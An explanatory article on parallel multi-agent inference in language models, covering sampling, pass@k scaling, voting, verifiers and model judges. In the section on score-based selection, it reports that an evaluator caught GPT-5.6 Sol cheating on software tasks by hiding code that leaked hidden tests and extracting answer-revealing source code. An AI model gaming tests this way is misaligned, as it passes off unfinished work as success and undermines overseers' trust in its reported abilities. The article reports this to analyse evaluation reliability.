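# Parallel multi-agent inference in frontier language models: higher benchmark scores, their cost and their reliability

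## What it means to run several copies of a model on one question

Parallel multi-agent inference answers one request by running several copies of a language model at once and combining their outputs. The user sees a single reply, which may draw on four, sixteen or a hundred runs of the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), for example, announced a setting named "ultra" that coordinates four agents in parallel by default. Developers accept the extra computation because it can raise scores on hard tasks and shorten the wait. How much the extra computation helps depends on how the copies divide the work and how the system arrives at a final answer.

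### Tokens, agents and harnesses

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software around it then picks one, appends it and runs the calculation again. Providers also charge by the token. At launch, OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million tokens written.

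The context is the text the model works from at a given step: the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has already written. Its length is limited, and xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) gives a maximum of 256,000 tokens for the model of that name. Two running copies of a model have the same parameters but separate contexts, so neither can use what the other has worked out unless software passes the text between them. Many design choices in this field concern what text to pass and when.

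A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate working before it answers. Developers usually train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching good answers. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 as examples.

An agent is one running copy of a model with its own context, often with tools such as web search or a command line that it can use over many steps. The software that runs it is called the harness, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes as the logic that coordinates model calls, tools and context. The harness can change a score substantially. In OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scores 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the standard harness. With two harness features switched on, one that keeps earlier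 reasoning available between steps and one that compresses long histories, the same model scores 38.3% and generates about a sixth as many tokens. So when a company reports that several agents beat one, it is comparing two harnesses around the same model, and other differences between those harnesses may explain part of the gain.

### Thinking longer or running more copies

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a request. There are two basic ways to increase it.

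*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines inference as sequential when later computations rely on earlier ones. The model may think for longer, or it may finish a whole solution and then write another that builds on it. In parallel inference, the model generates several solutions independently and a later step aggregates them. *ParaThinker* (2025) describes the contrast as depth against width.

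Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second. One agent that generates 80,000 tokens of reasoning takes a little over 13 minutes. Four agents that generate 20,000 tokens each in parallel cost roughly the same but finish in under three and a half minutes, plus the time for the final step. The single agent takes longer, but it can build on all of its earlier reasoning, while each of the four has only its own 20,000 tokens to build on.

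Longer reasoning and more parallel attempts both have limits. *ParaThinker* notes that very long chains of thought can slide into repetition or invented facts. Parallel attempts take a lot of computation on problems that the model almost never solves. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more computation. When Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave both methods equal token budgets on five open models and three benchmarks in *The Sequential Edge*, step-by-step refinement beat parallel voting in 95.6% of the configurations they tried. In practice, most systems combine the two methods, since each parallel agent is usually a reasoning model that thinks at length on its own.

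### One request through the simplest parallel system

In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the complexity in current harnesses reduces to two stages, reasoning in parallel and then summarising. Their system, built at the Chinese company Meituan, has little beyond these stages, so it is a good example to follow.

When a user submits a maths problem, the harness copies it to K agents, where K was 8 or 16 in the main experiments. Each agent solves the problem without access to the others' output. When all the agents have finished, the harness collects their attempts. It trims each one because the complete reasoning of sixteen agents would exceed the maximum context. It also shuffles the attempts so that their order doesn't affect the next step.

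Then one more run of a model, the same one by default, receives the trimmed attempts. It is prompted to weigh the reasoning in each attempt instead of following the majority, and to work out the answer afresh if every attempt looks wrong. The user receives only the answer from this final step, which is called synthesis. A simpler system could take a majority vote instead. If five of eight agents reach 18, two reach 26 and one reaches 14, the vote returns 18.

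The procedure uses the tokens of every attempt plus those of the final step, and it takes as long as the slowest agent plus the final step. Very little of it needs special software. The Meituan researchers also wrote the procedure up as plain-text instructions, and they report that a model working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code could load them, start the parallel agents itself and carry out the rest.

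### Why identical copies give different answers

A model asked the same question eight times can give different answers because the software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that the usual sequential and parallel methods both rely on this random sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these stay the same at T = 1 and become about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 100%. Always picking the top candidate is called greedy decoding.

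Even a small chance of picking different tokens at each step makes two copies unlikely to produce the same long text. If they have a 99% chance of picking the same token at each step, the chance that they still agree after 1,000 tokens is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Once they pick different tokens, each copy is continuing a different text, so one may set up an equation while the other starts trying cases.

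Random sampling leads the copies to work through a question differently, but they all have the same parameters and therefore the same gaps in knowledge. Developers can therefore also vary the copies on purpose, by giving them different prompts, tools or underlying models. Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026), in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared the two approaches. In one condition, three copies got the same instructions and differed only through random sampling. In the other, a model first wrote three strategies for the task, which differed in such things as which sources to prefer and how to check results.

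The paper favours deliberately varying the copies' strategies, but its results are mixed. The test used GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as web research and running code, with three levels of difficulty. When a judge chose among all three finished copies, varied strategies scored clearly higher at the middle level (38.7% against 23.1%) but lower at the easiest (51.9% against 56.7%).

### Three designs

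Most of the systems in this field follow one of three designs, or blend them.

The Meituan system uses independent attempts followed by selection. In this design, every agent gets the whole problem and none reads another's work. Selection can use a majority vote, a synthesis, or a verifier such as a test suite or a proof checker. Because each attempt is complete, the attempts can serve as a check on one another.

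In the lead-agent design, one agent divides the task into parts and hands them to subagents. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model gives an example in which the user supplies notes on two software releases, a separate subagent reads the notes for each, and the main agent merges their findings into a summary. Each subagent works in its own context, and the harness supplies the tools to start subagents, message them, wait for them and interrupt them. OpenAI advises keeping short tasks and dependent steps with the main agent. In a 2025 account of its own research system, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog, Anthropic adds that each subagent needs an objective, an output format and guidance on tools and sources. The subagents do not vote on an answer, and in OpenAI's example only one subagent reads each set of notes, so no other subagent would catch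 a misreading.

Teams that exchange findings fall between those two arrangements. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed in *Share More, Search Less* that isolated attempts at a maths problem keep rediscovering the same intermediate results. In their method, all the agents work on the whole problem but pause every 2,048 tokens while the model extracts short notes from each agent's latest work, such as a constraint, a counterexample or a partial result. The harness drops near-duplicates, pools the rest and can add entries from the pool to every agent's context. It starts sharing only after the flow of new findings has slowed, because sharing too early would push all the agents towards the same approach, and it stops once little new is coming in. One risk is that wrong notes can spread through the pool as easily as correct ones.

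### Replica and structural parallelism

Xu and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, offer two terms that apply across these designs. Replica parallelism means running several whole solutions to the same task at the same time. Structural parallelism means running parts of one solution at the same time, wherever one part doesn't need the result of another.

Running several replicas of a model on the same task mainly improves accuracy, because the system has several chances to get the answer right. Splitting the task into parts that run in parallel mainly saves time, because it shortens the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. If a report needs three searches of ten minutes each and then five minutes of writing, one agent working in order needs 35 minutes, while three subagents searching in parallel and a writer need 15. A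 system can also combine the two methods, with three replicas that each split their own work into parallel parts.

Xu and colleagues built such a combined system on Magentic-One, an existing framework in which a lead agent coordinates specialised agents, and ran both on GAIA with Alibaba's model Qwen-Plus. By default, their system starts three replicas, waits for two valid answers and has a judge choose between them.

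| GAIA level | Accuracy, original → parallel | Time in seconds | Tokens in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43.2% → 56.5% | 230 → 224 | 39 → 68 |
| 2 | 25.8% → 32.0% | 320 → 262 | 41 → 79 |
| 3 (hardest) | 9.2% → 10.0% | 772 → 268 | 50 → 82 |

The gain was nearly all in accuracy on easy tasks and nearly all in time on the hardest, where the model succeeds so rarely that three attempts do little to improve accuracy. The stopping rule also affected time and accuracy. Waiting for all three replicas, with the same varied strategies, took 338 seconds at level 1, longer than the original system. Taking the first valid answer cut that to 201 seconds, but accuracy fell to 35.7%, below that of the original system.

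Independent attempts are replica parallelism, and a lead agent with subagents is structural parallelism. Teams of agents that exchange findings through a common pool fit this classification less well, because it treats replicas as independent.

### Parallelism inside one model

Engineers also use the word "parallel" for computation within a single copy of a model. Many large models contain mixture-of-experts layers, which hold many small sub-networks and activate only a few for each token. These sub-networks are called experts, but they don't each write an answer. Operators also spread a large model over many chips, which calculate at the same time and combine their results to produce the next token. In both cases the model takes one context and produces one text. Adding chips may produce that text sooner, but it doesn't produce a second attempt to compare it with.

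One borderline case is ParScale, an earlier method discussed in *BatchParScale* (2026). It runs several passes over the same text at once, each with a different prefix, instead of sampling separate outputs. This adds parallel computation at test time but involves no separate agents.

### From majority votes to commercial products

This line of research began with *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per problem from Google's PaLM model and returned the most common answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with no further training. In 2023 several groups tried debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers over a few rounds. The 2024 study *Large Language Monkeys* sampled on a much larger scale and found, according to *BatchParScale*,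 that models kept solving new problems as the number of samples grew, especially where software could check the answers. Mixture-of-agents, also from 2024, passes the answers of several models to further models for improvement. Commercial modes followed in 2025. xAI released Grok 4 Heavy in July, at $300 a month according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). Google released Deep Think in August to subscribers of a plan that cost $250 a month, according to Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app*.

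These companies were vague about which design they were selling. xAI wrote of "parallel test-time compute" that lets the model consider several hypotheses at once, while Axios described agents that collaborate. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes generating many ideas at once and revising or combining them over time. That would fit independent attempts with a synthesis at the end about as well as a team that shares findings. In 2026, OpenAI described "ultra" more plainly, as a primary agent that delegates to subagents and combines their results.

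## Why more attempts raise the chance of a right answer

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p each time it tries. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1 of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and 44 attempts give 99%. Each attempt adds less than the one before. The second adds nine percentage points and the tenth adds fewer than four. When p is small, it takes about 1/p attempts to reach a 63% chance, so a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts to reach that level.

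### Why the average success rate misleads

Because p differs from one problem to the next, putting a benchmark's average p into the formula overestimates pass@k. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01. The average score on a single attempt is 25.5%, and with p = 0.255 the formula predicts that 16 attempts will solve 99% of the problems. The true figure is about 57%, because 16 attempts solve nearly all of the easier half but only 15% of the harder half. Any spread in difficulty causes an overestimate, because raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 increases pass@k far more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

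The gap is just as clear in current models. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing security flaws planted in real software, with four attempts per task. The third column below shows the result of applying the formula to the average score.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts, predicted | Four attempts, measured | Tasks passed always / sometimes / never |
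|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 98.8% | 79.2% | 132 / 66 / 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 98.4% | 72.8% | 138 / 44 / 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 96.8% | 73.6% | 92 / 92 / 66 |

Retries help only on tasks that a model passes sometimes. GPT-6 Astra is the most consistent of the eleven models and gains little from retries, while DeepSeek's model scores 6.6 points lower than Astra without retries and slightly higher with them. Some of the tasks that a model never passes may be ones its safety filter blocked, since the benchmark counts a refusal as a failure.

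### Where the power laws come from

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated attempts could go. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and counted the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which they called coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system managed 43%. A tiny model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of maths problems harder than GSM8K. Many of the curves followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the shortfall by the same factor. (The shortfall here is the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the unsolved share once that share is small.)

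*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why average performance over many problems follows a power law as attempts increase, when the chance that every attempt fails on any single problem shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Its check on 128 MATH problems confirmed that each problem improves exponentially even though the average follows a power law.

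How fast the unsolved share falls with more attempts depends on how many problems have a p close to zero, where p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and failed on those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p under 1/k. If the values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. With b = 0.3, making a hundred times as many attempts still leaves about a quarter of the previously unsolved problems unsolved.

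Forecasting success over many attempts from only a few is risky, because a few attempts give little information about problems with a success rate near zero. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual method, which draws a straight line through the early points on a logarithmic chart. Those points come from the same data, so they aren't independent, and the early slope may differ from the later one. The paper instead estimates the whole spread of difficulty from the number of successes on each problem, and uses most of its attempts on the hardest problems.

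Some problems stay out of reach even after thousands of attempts, although under a power law enough attempts would solve every problem. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, no Pythia model solved any problem from the programming benchmark CodeContests in 10,000 attempts. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, raised the number of attempts by Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 1,024 to 13,312. This produced a few more correct answers, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning behind them and judged them to be lucky guesses, which are possible because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

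### When only the best score counts

Some tasks have no single right answer, only a score, such as the speed of a program. If a scorer can rank the attempts, the user keeps the best one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, model this case by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score is then μ + σZ, where Z is a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attempt with the largest Z wins, so

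expected best of N = μ + σ·a_N

where a_N is the average value of the largest of N such draws. That largest draw tends to lie near the level u that one draw in N exceeds. The chance of exceeding u falls roughly as e^(−u²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives u = √(2 ln N). The approximation is close only for very large N:

| N | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact a_N | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.75 |
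| √(2 ln N) | 1.18 | 2.15 | 2.45 | 3.03 | 3.26 |

Ten attempts gain about one and a half standard deviations over a single one, and the next 90 attempts add only about one more.

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on 12 tasks, from tuning GPU programs to formal proofs, with about 100 independent runs of Qwen3.8-27B on each. Most runs lasted 12 hours. On a task of classifying the nodes of a graph, single runs had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts a score of 70.3 for the best of ten runs and 81.7 for the best of 100, and the measured scores were 69.1 and 81.5. Across the 12 tasks, 20 runs achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 runs.

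The formula fails where scores are far from normal. On an advertisement-placement task with a maximum score of 100, a batch of failed runs inflated the standard deviation to 17.9, so the formula predicts an impossible 107 for the best of 100. The measured figure was 77.3. What matters is the spread among the good runs, and it can be small. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on these tasks but varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. (The paper's main proposal replaces single agents with small teams, which a later section covers.)

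Part of the spread between runs may also be specific to the data used for scoring. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents tuned programs on one year of flight data. On a million flights from another year, the programs kept a third of their improvement and the spread between runs halved. By the formula above, this at least halves the gain from picking the best run.

### How much the attempts resemble one another

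When copies of one model have the same prompt and settings, their attempts at a given problem are independent. They still tend to take the same approach, and where that approach is wrong, p is low and they mostly fail together. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that if the successes of two attempts have correlation ρ across problems, k attempts are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the earlier example of an easy half and a hard half, ρ is 0.32, so 16 attempts are equivalent to 2.8. Putting 2.8 attempts and the average p into the pass@k formula gives 56%, close to the true 57%. The rule underestimates the benefit of large k, because the equivalent number of attempts can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.2 here, yet 500 attempts would solve nearly every problem.

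Other researchers measure how similar the text of the answers is, usually with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. At temperature 1.0, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), 245 of 253 pairs of models gave more similar answers than pairs of humans did.

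These figures probably overstate how similar the answers are, because answers to the same request share a topic even when they say different things about it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and form. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew less alike on 14 of 21. If models that write differently also solve different problems, this would favour mixing models over running more copies of one.

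More attempts often don't raise the chance of a right answer, since attempts can differ in wording and order while making the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models further apart on a basic measure of textual distance shared slightly more wrong answers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests a method that generates a large pool of attempts and picks sets that are both probable and far apart in their embeddings. On GSM8K, the method made the sets more varied but changed pass@k by no more than 0.01.

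### Ways to make attempts differ usefully

Variety among attempts helps when it changes p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, on the hard problems. Suppose a model has p = 0 on some problem with one prompt and p = 0.02 with another. A hundred attempts with the second prompt have an 87% chance of producing at least one right answer, while a hundred with the first have no chance. Fifty attempts with each have a 64% chance, so splitting them is a good choice for someone who doesn't know which prompt works.

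Temperature is the easiest setting to vary. Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of four sizes on five benchmarks at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 attempts per problem at each setting above zero. Pooling the attempts from all temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than 1,024 attempts at 0.6 alone, but took about twelve times the computation. Some of that gain may be due to chance. One problem counted as solvable at 0.7, with two correct attempts in 1,024, but not at 0.9. If the true success rate were two in 1,024 at both settings, 1,024 attempts would still produce no correct answer about one time in seven. The test with 13,312 attempts is better evidence. Using a single temperature solved no new problems, while spreading the same number of attempts over several temperatures gained 6.7 percentage points, although this was two problems out of 30, for one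 model.

*CarBoN* (2025) reports that the best temperature is higher for harder problems and for larger numbers of attempts. But in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, neither changing the temperature nor rephrasing the question made a meaningful difference. Those two tests used methods that build on earlier answers, so they are only indirect evidence about independent attempts.

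Changing the prompt seems to help when it changes the model's strategy. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) studied a model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. The model proved no new theorems when ordinary attempts increased from 32 to 64, but it kept proving new ones when prompts supplied different proof outlines. Inserting irrelevant comments lowered the score. Training can also provide some of this variety. According to *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), models trained on solutions with different strategies did better under repeated sampling in competitive programming and story planning, even compared with models whose training data came from a larger budget of ordinary samples.

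Combining different models helps if each can solve problems that the others can't. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5, Meta's Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon together passed 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, against 198 for Opus alone. The trio had twelve attempts per task to Opus's four, so the additional attempts may account for some of the extra 28 tasks. Adding weaker models didn't help when the total number of attempts stayed the same. In *Towards Better Exploration*, 60 attempts by the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B solved 82.8% of a set of olympiad problems, and 60 attempts split among it and two weaker models solved 82.0%.

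### What the user receives

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but the user receives one answer, so someone or something has to pick it. A user who runs Claude Opus 5.5 four times on a CWE-bench task and picks a result at random will be right 67.1% of the time on average, the same as with one attempt. Reaching the pass@4 score of 79.2% requires a verifier that recognises a correct repair.

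Brown and colleagues found that this gap widened when they raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but when they chose a final answer by majority vote or with reward models (models trained to score answers), the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Proof checkers and thorough software tests close the gap because the system can check each attempt and keep one that passes. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects that engineers using a coding agent "run it once and need it to work," rather than running it fifty times and picking the best output.

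## How one answer is chosen from many

The simplest method is a majority vote, which only requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. For free-form answers, a model has to group the ones that mean the same thing. Programs and essays usually differ too much to be counted as votes for the same answer, so those tasks need a verifier, a model acting as judge, or a synthesis of several answers.

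### Majority vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent attempts picks the right one with probability p. The vote is right if at least three attempts are right:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three attempts are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. With p = 0.9, the terms are 0.073, 0.328 and 0.590, so the vote is right 99% of the time. With p = 0.3, they are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so the vote is right only 16% of the time. Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right, so it can lower a benchmark score. If half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.3, single attempts average 60% and votes of five average 57.7%.

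When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. If 30% of attempts reach it and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong numbers, it will win a vote over many attempts. But if 35% of attempts agree on one wrong number, that number will nearly always win instead.

A vote can reject a right answer that the model has already produced, as results from a maths contest show. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, which sets 50 problems and allows five hours on one chip. The system made eight attempts per problem, stopped early if four agreed, and gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident of its tokens. It averaged 39.3 problems out of 50 over 21 runs. According to an analysis by the contest's hosts, the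 same model solves about 45.5 if a problem counts as solved when any of 20 attempts is right. Some of that gap exists because 20 attempts are more likely than eight to include a right answer, but on some problems the right answer was among the eight and lost the vote.

Nitarach also tried replacing some of the eight identical prompts with other strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. The mixtures scored 38 to 40, within the range of the ordinary runs (34 to 42). When all eight attempts used one of these strategies, they scored 36 to 39. A weak strategy can raise pass@k, because a single success is enough, but in a vote each weak attempt can offset a good one.

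### When attempts err together

As the previous section explained, copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and on those a vote often fails too.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this effect on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions and measured each error in powers of ten. Part of the error is common to all of a model's answers to a question, and the rest varies at random from one answer to the next. Averaging N answers shrinks only the random part:

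mean squared error = μ² + A + B/N

Here μ is the model's overall bias, A is the variance of the common error across questions, and B is the variance of the random error. For the median model, A made up 90.6% of A + B, so averaging even an unlimited number of answers could remove only 9.4% of that sum. Averaging 30 answers reduced the average size of the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the true value, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Most of these models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and all ran with reasoning modes off, so the common error may be smaller in stronger models.

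Majority votes on multiple-choice questions also often settle on a wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared real votes on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a simulation in which every question had the same success rate. In three of four setups, wrong answers almost never won the vote in the simulation but often won in the real data. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on more than half the questions in three medical benchmarks, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were incorrect.

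Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than others. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures, which suggests that shared errors won't disappear as models improve.

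*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model alone, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which hurt the vote. The vote also counted every model's answer equally, including those of the weaker models.

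Fortuna and Bertalanič found a small benefit from mixing models of similar accuracy. Teams of five such models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each one. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team of copies of its most accurate model. If one model is clearly the best, adding others to the vote is unlikely to improve the result.

### Tests and proof checkers

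A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to the ideal verifier because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. If it sometimes rejects a good attempt, the system can generate another.

Most verifiers also accept some wrong attempts, and making more attempts doesn't fix this. Suppose 10% of attempts are right and all of those pass, but 5% of the wrong attempts pass too. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so 69% of accepted answers (100/145) are right. The table shows the results when the system keeps trying until an attempt passes or it reaches a limit.

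| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 30 | 68.3% | 30.8% | 0.9% |

More attempts make the system more likely to return an answer, but that answer is still right only 69% of the time. Across a whole benchmark, later attempts are less likely to be right than earlier ones, because the easy problems pass within the first few tries and the hard ones remain. If only 1% of attempts at a hard problem are right, the answers that the same verifier accepts are right just 17% of the time.

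In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models retry short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, until a program passed the original tests. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of hidden tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

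Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o was on one try. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each faulty program that was accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. If the penalty is high enough, it is better not to use the model at all.

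These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would solve most of the tasks on the first try. But the limit comes from the arithmetic and applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass the tests. The experiment also relied on tests written by people. A coding agent often has to write its own, and if it misreads the task, its program and its test may share the same mistake.

### When the highest score wins

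Some verifiers give a score instead of a pass or a fail, and the system keeps the attempt with the highest score. If the score is the attempt's true quality plus some error, the winner will tend to have both high quality and an error in its favor. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. The best of ten attempts then scores on average 1.54 × √2 × σ, or about 2.2σ, above the mean, where 1.54 comes from the table of a_N in the previous section. On average, half of that is error, so the true gain in quality is about 1.1σ. With a perfect scorer, the gain would be 1.54σ.

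Attempts that exploit a flaw in the scorer are a worse problem. If 2% of attempts get full marks without doing the task, a user who runs one attempt has a 2% chance of receiving such a result. With 50 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one does this, and the scorer will rank it above every legitimate attempt that falls short of full marks.

Current models do exploit such flaws. The evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

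METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measure of the model's ability. Its evaluation did not involve choosing among parallel attempts, but a system that keeps the top-scoring attempt would count an undetected exploit as a success and select it over lower-scoring honest work.

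### A model as judge

When there is no test to run, a model can read the attempts and choose the best. It may assess each attempt separately or compare two at a time, keeping the better one to compare with the next attempt.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, measured how much of the pass@k score remains after one answer is chosen. Their benchmark has 496 tasks that take an agent many steps, such as finding obscure facts on the web, repairing software and handling customer requests. Five models made four attempts at each task and then compared their own attempts in pairs. The table gives the five models' averages.

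| Type of task | One attempt | Best of four (pass@4) | Majority vote | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 25.1% | 24.2% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | – | 25.2% |
| Reasoning over long texts | 38.0% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 42.7% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 66.4% | – | 52.2% |

Pairwise choice captured almost two-thirds of the possible gain in coding, about a quarter in reasoning and none in tool use. Voting captured a little under 60% in both search and reasoning. (In coding and tool use, Li and colleagues count votes over test outcomes or task scores, which a working system would not have, so the table omits them.)

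The reported voting scores may be too high. When two attempts disagree, the vote is tied and the paper's rule takes the first answer, so voting between two attempts should do no better than a single attempt. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 33.7% on search when voting between two attempts and 26.6% with one. The model that grouped the answers may also have been judging them.

Li and colleagues extended the coding and tool-use tests to 16 attempts for two of the models. The pass@k score, which counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, kept rising, but none of the selection methods tested matched it.

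Using a stronger model as judge did not solve the problem. On search tasks, DeepSeek-R1 was right 20.1% of the time with one attempt, but the figure fell to 7.0% when GPT-5 had to recognise the answer as correct. Li and colleagues suggest that models are better at judging their own work because they are familiar with its style. Their measure doesn't establish this, because it includes only correct attempts, and a model that approved everything it wrote would get a perfect score.

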